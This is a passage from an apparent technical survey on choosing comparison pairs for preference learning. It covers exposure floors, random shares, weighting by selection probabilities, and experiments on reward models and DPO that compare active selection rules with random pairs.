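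Ignoring differences between people has a similar effect when the questions adapt to each person. Suppose half the respondents value a handle at 20 and a pocket at 40, and the other half the reverse. The first question shows which feature a respondent values less, and the second measures that feature's value. The second answer is therefore always 20, although each feature is worth 30 on average. When Hauser and Toubia simulated respondents with varied tastes and fitted one set of values to all of them, the adaptive questions gave estimates 41% lower than a fixed design did.

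A model with separate values for each respondent avoids this bias, provided it includes the first question. Reward models usually describe only an average rater, but the language-model systems described earlier use everyone's answers together to choose pairs, so this particular bias need not arise in them. It could arise if a system chose each rater's questions based on that rater's own answers but fitted a single reward model for everyone.

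## Corrections: minimum exposure, weighting and reserved random comparisons

Penalties and the bootstrap adjust the estimates after raters' answers are collected, but they cannot supply missing answers. A designer can prevent these gaps by reserving some comparisons for options that the selection rule would otherwise show too rarely.

### Exposure floors and random shares

An exposure floor guarantees every option a minimum number of showings. With a random share, a fixed fraction of the questions use pairs drawn at random, and the adaptive rule chooses the pairs for the rest.

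A study with a budget of 1,000 comparisons over 50 options might choose 10% of the pairs at random. The 100 random pairs have 200 places, so each option appears in them four times on average, however poorly it has done. But each option has a 1.7% chance of appearing in none of the random pairs, and the chance that at least one of the 50 is left out is 59%. Guaranteeing each option at least four showings would take no more than the same 100 comparisons.

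Even if the 100 comparisons gave no information about the leading options, those options' standard errors would rise by only about 5%. Weak options can gain far more precision than the leading options lose. In the running example, E's standard error was still 1.46 after 10,000 rounds at Wu and Liu's limit for double Thompson sampling. With a 10% random share, E would appear in about 400 random pairs, and its standard error would be about 0.19 if the other strengths were well known.

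Minimum exposure also reduces bias. In the earlier example, where the system drops options after two early losses, requiring at least four showings per option would raise the average observed win rate from 0.40 to 0.46, closer to the true 0.50.

Four showings are still too few for a precise estimate, because without a prior they leave a standard error of at least 1. Choosing opponents more carefully would help, since comparing E with D provides twice as much information as comparing E with a random opponent. But pairing options based on earlier answers brings back the bias that stretches the scale under Swiss pairing.

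A system can meet a floor in its first few rounds, but those early answers don't protect against later drift, whereas a random share keeps supplying new answers. Suppose 1% of candidate replies are of some neglected kind, and the reward model trains on the latest 3,200 comparisons, as in the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues. With a 10% random share, about six of those comparisons would include a reply of that kind. For language models, a random share is also more practical than a floor, because nearly every reply is new and raters will see it only once.

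If the raters are also users, showing them poor options makes their experience worse. In the running example, the two options in a random pair fall short of the best by a combined 2.7 units of strength on average, so using random pairs in a constant share of rounds makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, avoid this by counting regret only for the first option in each pair. After an early stage with some fully random pairs, their method always puts the apparent best option first and draws its opponent at random, so the random opponent adds nothing to the counted regret.

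They prove that the largest error in any option's parameters shrinks at about $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. They also derive the estimates' approximate distribution, which makes confidence intervals possible. But the proof assumes that every option is the best choice in a reasonable share of contexts, which rules out an option like E that is never the best. It also requires a very long first stage, about 80 billion rounds for ten options, ignoring constants and logarithms.

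### A convergence theorem for adaptive comparisons

Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the posterior of a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model concentrates on the true strengths even when earlier answers determine later pairs. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The number of options is fixed, and no two have the same true strength.
- Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the system chooses each pair using only earlier pairs and answers, apart from independent random numbers.
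- The prior is normal with a finite variance, and the strengths sum to zero.
- Every pair keeps a positive share of the comparisons in the long run. If $n_{ij}$ of the first $K$ comparisons are between $i$ and $j$, then $n_{ij}/K$ must eventually stay above some fixed minimum.

The last condition is the reason for the random share. Let $s^*$ be the true strengths, $s$ any other candidate, and $D_{ij}(s)$ the divergence between the true chance that $i$ beats $j$ and the chance that $s$ predicts. With many comparisons, the log-likelihood $\ell$ satisfies

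$$\frac{\ell(s)-\ell(s^*)}{K}\approx-\sum_{i<j}\frac{n_{ij}}{K}\,D_{ij}(s).$$

Any wrong candidate mispredicts at least one pair. If that pair keeps a positive share of the comparisons, the right-hand side stays below zero and the candidate's likelihood relative to the truth shrinks exponentially. The argument fails for a candidate that is wrong only about pairs the system stops showing, because their terms go to zero. A rule that always picks the most informative pair may stop showing some pairs. If a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons is reserved for random selection, then in each round every pair is shown with probability at least $\varepsilon$ divided by the total number of pairs.

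Under the theorem, the posterior also becomes approximately normal, with a spread that shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, if in addition the average information per comparison converges to a limit. This normality provides a basis for confidence intervals, as the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. Reserving a random share of comparisons does not guarantee that the average converges. A rule that alternated between ever longer phases, each favouring different pairs, could prevent convergence while still satisfying the condition on shares.

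The condition on shares is stronger than necessary, because a Bradley-Terry model can determine every gap as long as raters keep comparing a connected network of pairs. The theorem also guarantees little in short runs. With 50 options there are 1,225 pairs, so a 10% random share gives each pair an average of one random showing per 12,250 comparisons, twelve times the budget in the example above.

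In simulations with 15 options and 450 comparisons, Jayasinghe and colleagues tried choosing up to 20% of the comparisons at random. At 20%, the proportion of pairs shown rose from 49% to 72% under the entropy rule and from 66% to 81% under KG-SSR. The rankings did not improve, and were sometimes slightly better with no random pairs. This suggests that random pairs do little harm to the rankings, but the experiment measured only the order of the options. Random pairs should do more to improve the estimated gaps and intervals for neglected options.

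### Weighting by selection probabilities

If a system records the probability with which it chose each question, an analyst can use those probabilities to correct for uneven exposure. In the simplest case, each round shows at most one option to a rater. Let $e_t$ be the probability that option $k$ is shown in round $t$, given everything that came before, and let $y_t$ be the result. The inverse-probability-weighted estimate of its average result is

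$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{k\text{ shown in round }t\}\;y_t}{e_t}.$$

An answer that had a one in ten chance of being collected counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar answers that the system would have missed on average.

Suppose that, after an option loses its first two comparisons with a fixed reference, the system shows it with a small probability in each of the next eight rounds instead of dropping it. The option truly wins half the time. After such a start, the weighted estimate behaves as follows:

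| Selection probability after two losses | Weight of each later answer | Average estimate | Chance that the estimate is zero | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.4% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.40 | 66% | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.40 | 96% | 2.0 |

The average of 0.40 exactly offsets the luckier starts, so the estimate is unbiased overall. But at a selection probability of 0.1, one later win gives an estimated win rate of 1.0, and two wins give 2.0, which is impossible. At 0.01, the estimate is nearly always zero and occasionally 10. The variance grows roughly as one over the selection probability. If that probability is zero, weighting cannot make up for the missing answers.

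Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out a second problem. The system shows an option often if it does well early on by chance, which makes its weighted estimate precise, and rarely if it does badly, which makes the estimate erratic. Over many experiments, the estimates mix these two cases and have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the usual 95% intervals are unreliable.

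Their correction has two parts. First, they replace each weighted result with

$$\Gamma_t=\hat m_t+\frac{\mathbf 1\{k\text{ shown in round }t\}}{e_t}\,(y_t-\hat m_t),$$

where $\hat m_t$ is the option's estimated average from earlier rounds. Now the large weight multiplies only the difference between the result and what earlier answers predicted. For an option that wins half the time and has a selection probability of 0.1, a good estimate $\hat m_t$ cuts the variance of each term from 4.75 to 2.5.

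Second, they average the $\Gamma_t$, giving more weight to rounds in which the option was more likely to be shown. Since the variance of $\Gamma_t$ is roughly proportional to $1/e_t$, a weight of $\sqrt{e_t}$ makes every round contribute about the same variance, however $e_t$ changed during the experiment. The estimate is then approximately normal. A variant gives even less weight to rounds in which the option was unlikely to be shown, and it produced narrower intervals in simulations.

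The proof allows selection probabilities to shrink, but more slowly than $1/t$. Rules with the lowest possible regret reduce the probabilities of weak options faster than that, so the method needs a minimum probability, though this can require few showings. Hadad and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on three options for 100,000 rounds with a minimum of $\tfrac13t^{-0.7}$, which guarantees about 35 showings per option. When the gaps between options were large, the worst option was shown only about 50 times, yet the weighted method's intervals had roughly the right coverage. Ordinary averages often had smaller errors, especially when the gaps were large, but their intervals missed the true value far too often when there was little or no gap.

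### Ties and batches

Ties make estimation harder because the selection probabilities may never settle. When two options are equally good, Thompson sampling may favour either one for a long time, depending on chance in the early answers. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, prove that the ordinary estimate of the difference between the options is then not normally distributed, however large the batches of answers, even if each option always has at least a fixed minimum probability of being shown. Small differences have a similar effect in finite samples.

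Their remedy relies on the selection probabilities staying fixed within each batch. They estimate the gap separately in each batch, divide it by that batch's standard error, and combine the results. This remains valid even if all options become more or less popular over time, provided the gap between them stays the same. In simulations with 25 answers per batch, their method controlled false positives better than the weighted method of Hadad and colleagues with fewer than about 300 answers in total. With 500 or more, both were reliable, and the weighted method detected real gaps slightly more often.

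Batches are common in language-model training, but a batch of 64 comparisons, each about a different prompt, contains no repeated pairs. The batch method would better suit a leaderboard, where many raters compare the same few models.

*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) extends weighting to models fitted by maximum likelihood, including logistic regression. The method multiplies each answer's log-likelihood by the square root of its inverse selection probability. The paper's simulations used two tied options and clipped Thompson sampling, which kept both probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The unweighted 90% confidence regions contained the truth too rarely, even with more data, while the weighted regions had reliable coverage. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) instead provides asymptotically normal estimates of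 the average result of a policy that adapts to context, and allows exploration to shrink towards zero without reaching it.

### From single options to pairs

Hadad and colleagues' method and the batch method both estimate averages of single-option results. In a comparison, an option's result also depends on its opponent. Weighting by the probability of each pair could still estimate an option's average win rate against a random opponent (0.08 for E) without assuming a Bradley-Terry model, but turning win rates into strengths requires a model of choice.

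Logistic regression is the closest bridge, since a Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on differences between options. With $q_t$ for the selection probability of the set $S_t$, the weighted log-likelihood would be

$$\sum_t\frac{1}{\sqrt{q_t}}\,\log P(y_t\mid S_t,s).$$

The theorem for logistic regression does not seem to exclude this use if the number of options is fixed and the probability of every pair in use stays above a fixed minimum. But Zhang and colleagues tested only single-option results.

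Weighting is much harder when raters compare pairs than when they see single options, because there are many more pairs. Take the 50 options again, with a 10% random share and an adaptive rule that always picks the same pair. That pair has a probability of about 0.90 and every other pair about 0.00008, so their square-root weights are about 1.05 and 111. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the 100 random ones would carry 92% of the total weight. If each question showed a single option, they would carry 70%. The analyst can reduce the imbalance by using a reference distribution other than the uniform one, but has to choose it without looking at the answers.

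Square-root weights also assume that the choice model is correct. If it is wrong, weighting by the full inverse probability would still estimate the strengths that uniformly random pairs would have given, but the largest weight would be about 11,000 times the smallest. A Bayesian analyst who trusts the prior and the choice model needs no weights, as the previous section explains.

### Selection probabilities under Thompson sampling

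All these weighting methods need the selection probabilities, but Thompson sampling does not calculate them. Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, derives exact formulas for them. If option $j$'s draws have density $f_j$ and cumulative distribution $F_j$, option 1 ranks first with probability

$$\pi_1=\int f_1(r)\prod_{j\ge2}F_j(r)\,dr.$$

The integral adds up, over every value $r$ that option 1 might draw, the probability density of $r$ times the chance that all the other options draw less than $r$. For normal posteriors it becomes a multivariate normal probability, which standard software can evaluate. For Beta posteriors it becomes a finite sum, but each added option multiplies the number of terms. With 50 options and a second Beta parameter of 10 for each, the main formula would have $10^{49}$ terms.

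Jeunen tested the formulas on simulated recommendation data, using them to estimate the average reward a Thompson sampling policy would have earned if deployed. The weighted estimates approached the true value as the data grew. Such estimates can help a company compare recommendation policies without trying each one on its users.

These results are for single options, but they extend to some pairwise rules. If double Thompson sampling redraws until the two options differ, the probability of the pair $i$ and $j$ is

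$$q_{ij}=\frac{\pi_i\pi_j}{1-\pi_i}+\frac{\pi_i\pi_j}{1-\pi_j}.$$

For three options that rank first in 60%, 30% and 10% of draws, the probabilities of the three pairs are 0.71, 0.22 and 0.08. Jeunen's formula treats the options' draws as independent, but comparisons make strengths correlated, so the calculation must include their covariances. If the system picks a random reply after a fixed number of failed redraws, $q_{ij}$ must also include the probability of choosing the pair that way.

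With an ensemble, $\pi_i$ is the share of networks that score reply $i$ highest, so it is exactly zero for most replies in a set of 100. Those replies can be shown only through the random fallback or a reserved share of random comparisons. Without one of these, weighting cannot correct for the missing replies.

### Changing the aim

Researchers use weighting to try to answer a question that the selection rule was not designed for. Hadad and colleagues observe that a design that targets the question of interest from the start does not undersample the options that matter for the answer. Russo's top-two version of Thompson sampling is such a design for finding the best option. It redraws until it has two different candidates, then measures one of them at random.

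Top-two sampling measures close rivals more often than ordinary Thompson sampling does, but it still rarely measures weak options. Suppose the posterior for A has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2, B's has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.3, and E's has mean -2 and standard deviation 1. Ordinary Thompson sampling measures B 20% of the time. The top-two rule measures it about half the time, so the experiment shows sooner whether B is worse than A. E gets less than 0.1% of the measurements under either rule.

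For comparisons, the version of double Thompson sampling used for language models already includes most of this change, and the reversed variant adds options that might be the worst.

### Reserved random comparisons

A model's measured accuracy depends on which pairs make up the test. In the running example, a model with exact estimates of every strength would correctly predict the winner of A against B only 57% of the time, because the two are so close, but would be right 81% of the time on random pairs. A good model will therefore look poor if it is tested on comparisons chosen by an adaptive rule that concentrates on close pairs.

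The same comparisons can also hide serious errors. Suppose a second model ranks everything correctly except E, which it places between B and C. Its accuracy would still be 57% on A against B but would fall to 66% on random pairs. Similarly, two selection rules are hard to compare if each is tested on the pairs it selected.

The remedy is to reserve some random pairs for testing and keep their answers out of training and selection. With 100 reserved comparisons, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 81% extends about 8 percentage points either side, and with 400 it extends about 4. The pairs should come from the population on which the model will be used. For example, the test for a reward model that will guide training should include the kinds of bad reply the model will have to score.

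Random comparisons used for exploration cannot serve as a reserved sample once the model has trained on their answers. A compromise that needs fewer comparisons is to have the current model predict the answer to each random comparison before training on it. This tests each version of the model fairly, but the average score measures a series of earlier models rather than the final one.

An analyst might also want to check the adaptive estimates by estimating all the strengths from the random comparisons alone, but that takes more data. Han and colleagues prove that, for networks of randomly chosen pairs, all the estimates converge if each pair's chance of inclusion is larger, by a logarithmic factor, than the chance needed to connect the network. With 50 options, connecting the network takes about 96 pairs, and the extra factor raises this to about 375, ignoring constants. A random sample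 of 100 could be enough to test the model's predictions but would often be too small to replace its estimates.

Random data are also useful for testing new selection rules. The replay method evaluates a new rule on old records without using selection probabilities, but Jeunen notes that it requires the old system to have chosen uniformly at random.

### What to record

Several corrections become impossible if the system does not save the necessary information when it asks each question:

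| What to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every question and answer in order, including screening questions and dropped options | Fitting the full likelihood, so that the selection rule drops out |
| The candidates available in each round | Counting the options that raters never saw |
| The probability of the set shown, under the rule in force at the time | Inverse-probability and square-root weighting |
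| Whether the pair was adaptive, random or reserved for testing | Keeping test answers out of training |
| The rule's code and settings, the model version and the random seed | Simulating the whole assessment again for the bootstrap |
| The rater and the date | Checking whether preferences differ between people or change over time |

The recorded probability has to include every way the set could have been chosen. In the example with 50 options, the random share will sometimes pick the same pair as the adaptive rule. The right probability for that pair is still about 0.90. If the system recorded 0.00008 instead, the answer would get more than 100 times the square-root weight it should have.

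## Experiments on language models: fewer labels, and cases where random pairs did better

In some experiments on language models, systems that chose pairs by uncertainty needed about a tenth as many labels. In others, random pairs did as well as actively selected ones, or better. AI systems, rather than people, supplied nearly all the labels.

### Picking the best of 100 replies

Dwaracherla and colleagues had each selection rule pick two of Gemini Nano's 100 replies to a prompt from Anthropic's public collection of requests for help. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the human rater. It agreed with the human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs.

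Dwaracherla and colleagues measured each reward model's win rate on 2,048 new prompts. The win rate depends on how well the model picks the best of 100 replies. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000. The percentage saving seemed to grow with the amount of data, although the researchers say their plots are not conclusive.

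Much of the reduction in labels depended on uncertainty estimates. The best rule without them, Boltzmann exploration, did much worse than double Thompson sampling. Infomax also used uncertainty estimates but fell far behind after its strong start, so they were not enough by themselves.

Random pairs suit this test badly. A good reward model's final choice is usually between very good replies, but two replies drawn at random from 100 are both among the ten best less than 1% of the time, or in only about 270 of 30,000 random comparisons. Double Thompson sampling often compares very good replies with each other.

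Double Thompson sampling also tends to correct the errors that matter most for this test, which are the model's overestimates of poor replies. It is likely to show an overestimated reply to the rater, whose answers will usually lower the estimate.

The win rates under all the rules appeared to level off eventually. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reward models.

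### Separating online learning from pair selection

Asghari and colleagues let the language model improve while the answers came in. They started from a version of Google's Gemma with nine billion parameters, which had learned from example replies but not yet from preferences. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human choices. They compared four procedures, with one comparison per prompt:

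| Procedure | Model that writes the replies | Pair the rater sees | When the language model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random replies | After all the answers are in |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Two random replies | Every 25,600 answers, starting afresh |
| Online | Current model | Two random replies out of 16 | Every 64 answers |
| Online with infomax | Current model | The pair out of 16 with the most uncertain outcome | Every 64 answers |

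Online training with infomax needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold gain combines the effects of online learning and pair selection, because the two procedures differ in both.

The plain online procedure helps to separate these effects, because it did much better than offline training even though it showed raters random pairs. Some of that gain probably came from collecting answers about better replies as the model improved. Some may have come from differences in training, since the online procedure also trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its sixteen replies, while the offline procedure used random pairs.

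Adding infomax raised the win rate further. It also required replacing the reward model's final linear layer with a small neural network that had an ensemble attached. Asghari and colleagues report that such a network did not improve the other procedures, so the further gain probably came from choosing better pairs.

They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each give enormous gains, but they report the saving in labels only for the two combined. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter article on the paper, notes that periodic and plain online training helped but did not match the combined method. Infomax should therefore save less than the full tenfold for a developer whose system already learns online.

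One of their examples suggests why selection helps even among replies from a single model. The prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair with the least uncertain outcome was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most uncertain outcome was "positive" and "Neutral." If twelve of the sixteen replies were "positive" and four were "neutral", the rater would be choosing between two versions of the same answer in 60% of random pairs.

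Asghari and colleagues also project a gain of 1,000 times, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. This figure is an extrapolation. For each procedure, they fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac na\right)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. They then extended the curves for offline training and online training with infomax.

With these curves, the gain grows as a power of the number of labels. To go from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, it must multiply by about 2.3 each time the number of labels doubles. If that factor were 1.7, the gain at one million labels would be about 200. The offline curve must also hold for 5,000 times as many labels as were collected. Both curves approach a win rate of 100%, which a Bradley-Terry rater would produce only if the improved model's lead in reward grew without limit.

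### Building datasets for other models

Melikidze and colleagues tested which pairs make the best dataset for training new models. Thirty open language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote a reply to every prompt. A selection rule picked two of the thirty replies, and an AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The reply with the higher average score won the comparison.

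Melikidze and colleagues measured success by training two new models on each finished dataset of about 60,000 pairs, rather than by using the ensemble of reward models that had guided the active rules. They tested the first, a reward model, on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that covers areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. They tested the second, a language model trained with DPO, on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat quality.

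The table shows the judge's average scores for the replies in each dataset and how much each new model improved over its starting point. The "fixed Qwen pair" method always compares a reply from a small Qwen model with one from a much larger Qwen model and counts the larger model's reply as better, so it needs no labels.

| Selection rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gap | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average gain after DPO |
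|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.855 | 4.584 | 0.271 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Infomax | 3.666 | 3.156 | 0.510 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Random | 4.522 | 3.564 | 0.958 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 4.549 | 2.924 | 1.625 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.705 | 2.113 | 2.592 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Reversed variant | 4.752 | 1.968 | 2.784 | 0.312 | 0.127 |

From a starting score of 0.290 on RewardBench 2, the new reward model reached 0.568 with random pairs but only 0.514 with double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling also scored below random pairs on three further sets of prompts, by 0.004, 0.022 and 0.117. DeltaUCB scored above random pairs on all three, by 0.023 to 0.039. Infomax scored slightly above random pairs on two sets and 0.054 below on the other.

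The best rules' leads over random pairs are less certain than they appear in the table. Melikidze and colleagues count differences of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. In their runs with five random seeds, the reversed variant and DeltaUCB had average gains of 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs in the table.

Tuning may explain part of the drop. Melikidze and colleagues tried up to twelve combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on the benchmark. The reversed variant's gain had a standard deviation of 0.025 across seeds. With that much variation, the best of twelve single runs would be about 0.04 too high on average, even if all twelve combinations were equally good. Double Thompson sampling was tuned the same way and still scored below random pairs.

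### Why two strong replies can make a weak training pair

Melikidze and colleagues explain the poor results of double Thompson sampling with the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the gap in quality between two replies matters more than how good they are. Even the losing replies in the pairs the method chose averaged 4.584 out of 5, and a new model learns little from comparing two strong replies when one is only slightly better.

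The labels for close pairs were probably also less reliable. On an existing set of labelled pairs, the judge gave the preferred reply the higher score 76.7% of the time. It probably makes more mistakes when two replies are almost equally good.

This is consistent with the earlier result that near-ties are the most informative, because that result applies when each option has its own separate strength. Two strong replies may have nearly the same features, in which case comparing them reveals little about the features' weights.

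The three rules with the largest gaps also gave the largest average gains in the DPO results, at least 0.120, while none of the others exceeded 0.046. With the reversed variant or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better language models than 60,000 random pairs. The fixed Qwen pair did best of all and used no labels.

For reward models, the gap explains less. Infomax had about half the gap of random pairs, but its reward models scored slightly better on RewardBench 2, while the fixed Qwen pair had a larger gap than random pairs and scored far worse. Variety may matter more. Infomax often chose small, older models whose replies varied in quality, whereas the fixed Qwen pair supplied replies from only two closely related models. Melikidze and colleagues also suggest that variety matters more than large gaps, based on how well random pairs did.

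The saving in labels was also smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on a full dataset built without active selection. The saving of five-sixths therefore applies mainly to DPO.

Even for language models, the advantage of active selection over random pairs depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SimPO. With IPO, the average gains were 0.123 for random pairs, 0.128 for double Thompson sampling and 0.158 for the reversed variant. With SimPO, they were 0.166, 0.103 and 0.181, in the same order. Infomax had done little harm with DPO, but with IPO the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero.

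The gain also depended on which models were in the candidate pool. With all thirty models, DPO on pairs from the reversed variant gave an average gain of 0.112. With only the fifteen largest, the gain fell to 0.017, presumably because the pool contained too few weak replies. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models gave 0.090 and required a third as many generated replies as the full pool.

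### Active rules that did not beat random pairs

A model that learns from its own replies has a narrower pool to choose from. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random selection with an active rule in online DPO, where the language model keeps writing new replies and learning from comparisons of them. The active rule had two steps:

1. Keep the prompts for which the model's replies have the highest entropy, meaning that the model is least sure what to write.
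2. From these prompts, pick the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implied reward.

The experiments used four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The raters were AI judges, ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The measure of success was the share of comparisons in which the trained model's reply beat one from its starting version.

Neither rule was consistently better. In the harmlessness tests, each rule had the higher average win rate in six of twelve combinations of model and judge. In the general instruction tests, random selection did better in six of nine. With GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on random pairs won 54.7% of comparisons, while the one trained on actively chosen pairs won 49.0%, no better than the starting version.

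The active rule also took about twenty times as long as random selection. One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9, because the rule had to generate and score many more candidates. A large saving in human labels might justify this delay, but the rule showed no such saving.

The active rule's clearest benefit was preventing collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused reward model as judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on seven general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed with the active rule. But these are averages of three runs, and the standard deviation under random selection was 15.9 points. One run that lost about 28 points and two that lost nothing would give almost the same figures, so a single run may account for the difference.

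The active rule did not reliably protect accuracy in other settings. On general instructions with the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points of accuracy under the active rule but improved slightly under random selection. With a stronger judge, it lost 10.4 points under random selection and 0.7 under the active rule.

The collapses also show that a win rate can be misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B's replies grew shorter until all sixteen in a sample were empty, yet by then its win rate against the starting version was above 70%.

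Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs did well because a modern language model's own replies already provide a useful training signal. However, they tested only one active rule, and it did not measure epistemic uncertainty. High entropy can mean that a prompt has many good answers, and a large gap in implied reward means that the model already predicts which reply will win.

### Small gains and large ones on reasoning tasks

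Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, compared random selection with three active rules on problems that have correct answers. In each of four rounds, GPT-5 judged 300 pairs with the correct answers in front of it, and the language model then trained on the results. One rule favoured high entropy, another favoured pairs for which the model's preference was least certain, and the third combined the two. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after 1,200 labels:

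| Model and task | Random | Entropy | Uncertain preference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

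Active selection helped most in physics. With Qwen3-4B, the combined rule reached 46.7% after 600 labels, more than random selection reached with 1,200. On competition mathematics, random selection did slightly better than all three active rules with the same model. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 88% of the problems before training, so no rule had much room to do better than the others.

The correct answers may have made active selection easier. When a judge can check which reply is right, its labels rarely conflict, so an uncertain prediction usually means that the model has something to learn. For matters of taste, it could instead mean that raters disagree.

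Xu and colleagues' method, CoAct, did better than all these rules in the final round, mostly because of two additions to its selection rule. It adds pairs that the model labels itself, based on how often its answers agree, and it generates new practice questions. On school mathematics with Llama3-8B, the full method reached 43.6%, compared with 36.4% for the selection rule alone and 34.6% for random selection. On competition mathematics, the selection rule alone was level with random selection.

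An older paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), tested two ensemble-based selection rules on human preferences: a form of Thompson sampling, and selection by the variance of the predictions. Neither gave a significant improvement. This is probably because the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors, as tests on artificial data with a known amount of noise showed, and selecting by such uncertainty is close to selecting at random.

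### Why the results disagree

The experiments differed in their candidates, raters and tests as well as in their selection rules:

| Study | Candidates for each prompt | Source of labels | What the test measured | Active selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 from one fixed model | Simulated rater | Picking the best of 100 replies from the same model | About a tenth of the labels with double Thompson sampling |
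| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from an improving model | Simulated rater | Quality of that model's replies | Higher win rate with infomax |
| Melikidze and colleagues | One from each of 30 models | AI judge | A new reward model's scores on a public benchmark | Worse with double Thompson sampling, often better with DeltaUCB |
| Oh and colleagues | Several from an improving model | AI judges | Quality of that model's replies | No consistent gain |
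| Xu and colleagues | 8 from an improving model | GPT-5 with correct answers | Problems solved | Large gains on some tasks, none on others |

Double Thompson sampling gave the best results for Dwaracherla and colleagues and some of the worst for Melikidze and colleagues. The results probably differ because the first group tested how well a reward model picks the best of one language model's replies, while the second tested how well it judges replies in general. This is an interpretation, because neither group scored the same reward models on both tests.

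The running example shows how two such tests can rank the same reward models differently. A reward model that misplaces only E, putting it between B and C, still picks A as the best of the five, but it gets two of the ten pairs wrong. Another that only swaps A and B gets just one pair wrong, but it picks B as the best, which is 0.3 lower in strength than A. The first model is therefore better for best-of-five sampling, though the second is better at judging pairs in general.

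Double Thompson sampling tends to produce errors like the first model's, because it concentrates on possible winners and rarely checks the order of the rest. Infomax also spreads its comparisons over weaker replies. This fits Infomax's results in the two studies, where it fell behind at picking the best of 100 but did slightly better than random pairs on RewardBench 2.

A second difference is which reward model was tested. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the one that had helped to choose the pairs. Melikidze and colleagues chose pairs with an ensemble built on an existing, highly rated reward model, then trained a new reward model on the answers. The ensemble could probably recognise poor replies from the start, so double Thompson sampling seldom showed them to the judge. The new model had to learn from scratch what a poor reply looks like, using a dataset that contained few of them.

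Asghari and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their training procedure also needs accurate scores for bad replies. Infomax may also waste fewer questions when the language model keeps improving, because the worst kinds of reply gradually disappear from the candidates. Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling, so it could have done better or worse than infomax in their system.

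Oh and colleagues also measured the quality of a model's own replies, so the type of test cannot explain why they found no consistent gain. Their selection rule is a more likely reason. Like DeltaUCB, it was designed to pick pairs with a large gap in quality, but its pool held replies from a single model, where such gaps may be rare. Unlike infomax, it was also not designed to find where the reward estimates were unreliable.

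Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, described earlier, beat random selection both at predicting held-out preferences and, on average, at picking the best of eight replies. They reported the second improvement as a percentage of the gain that a reward model trained on random pairs gives over choosing a reply at random. For example, if that model raised the judges' score by 0.50 and one trained on the greedy rule's pairs raised it by 0.55, the improvement would be 10%.

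## Results with human respondents: surveys and model leaderboards

Apart from the exam-marking data, most of the evidence so far comes from simulated raters and AI judges. A simulated rater usually draws each answer from the same choice model that the analyst later fits, so its error rate on each pair matches the model and doesn't rise as it answers more questions. Human raters get tired, disagree with each other, and can be influenced by what else is on the screen.

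### What simulated raters leave out

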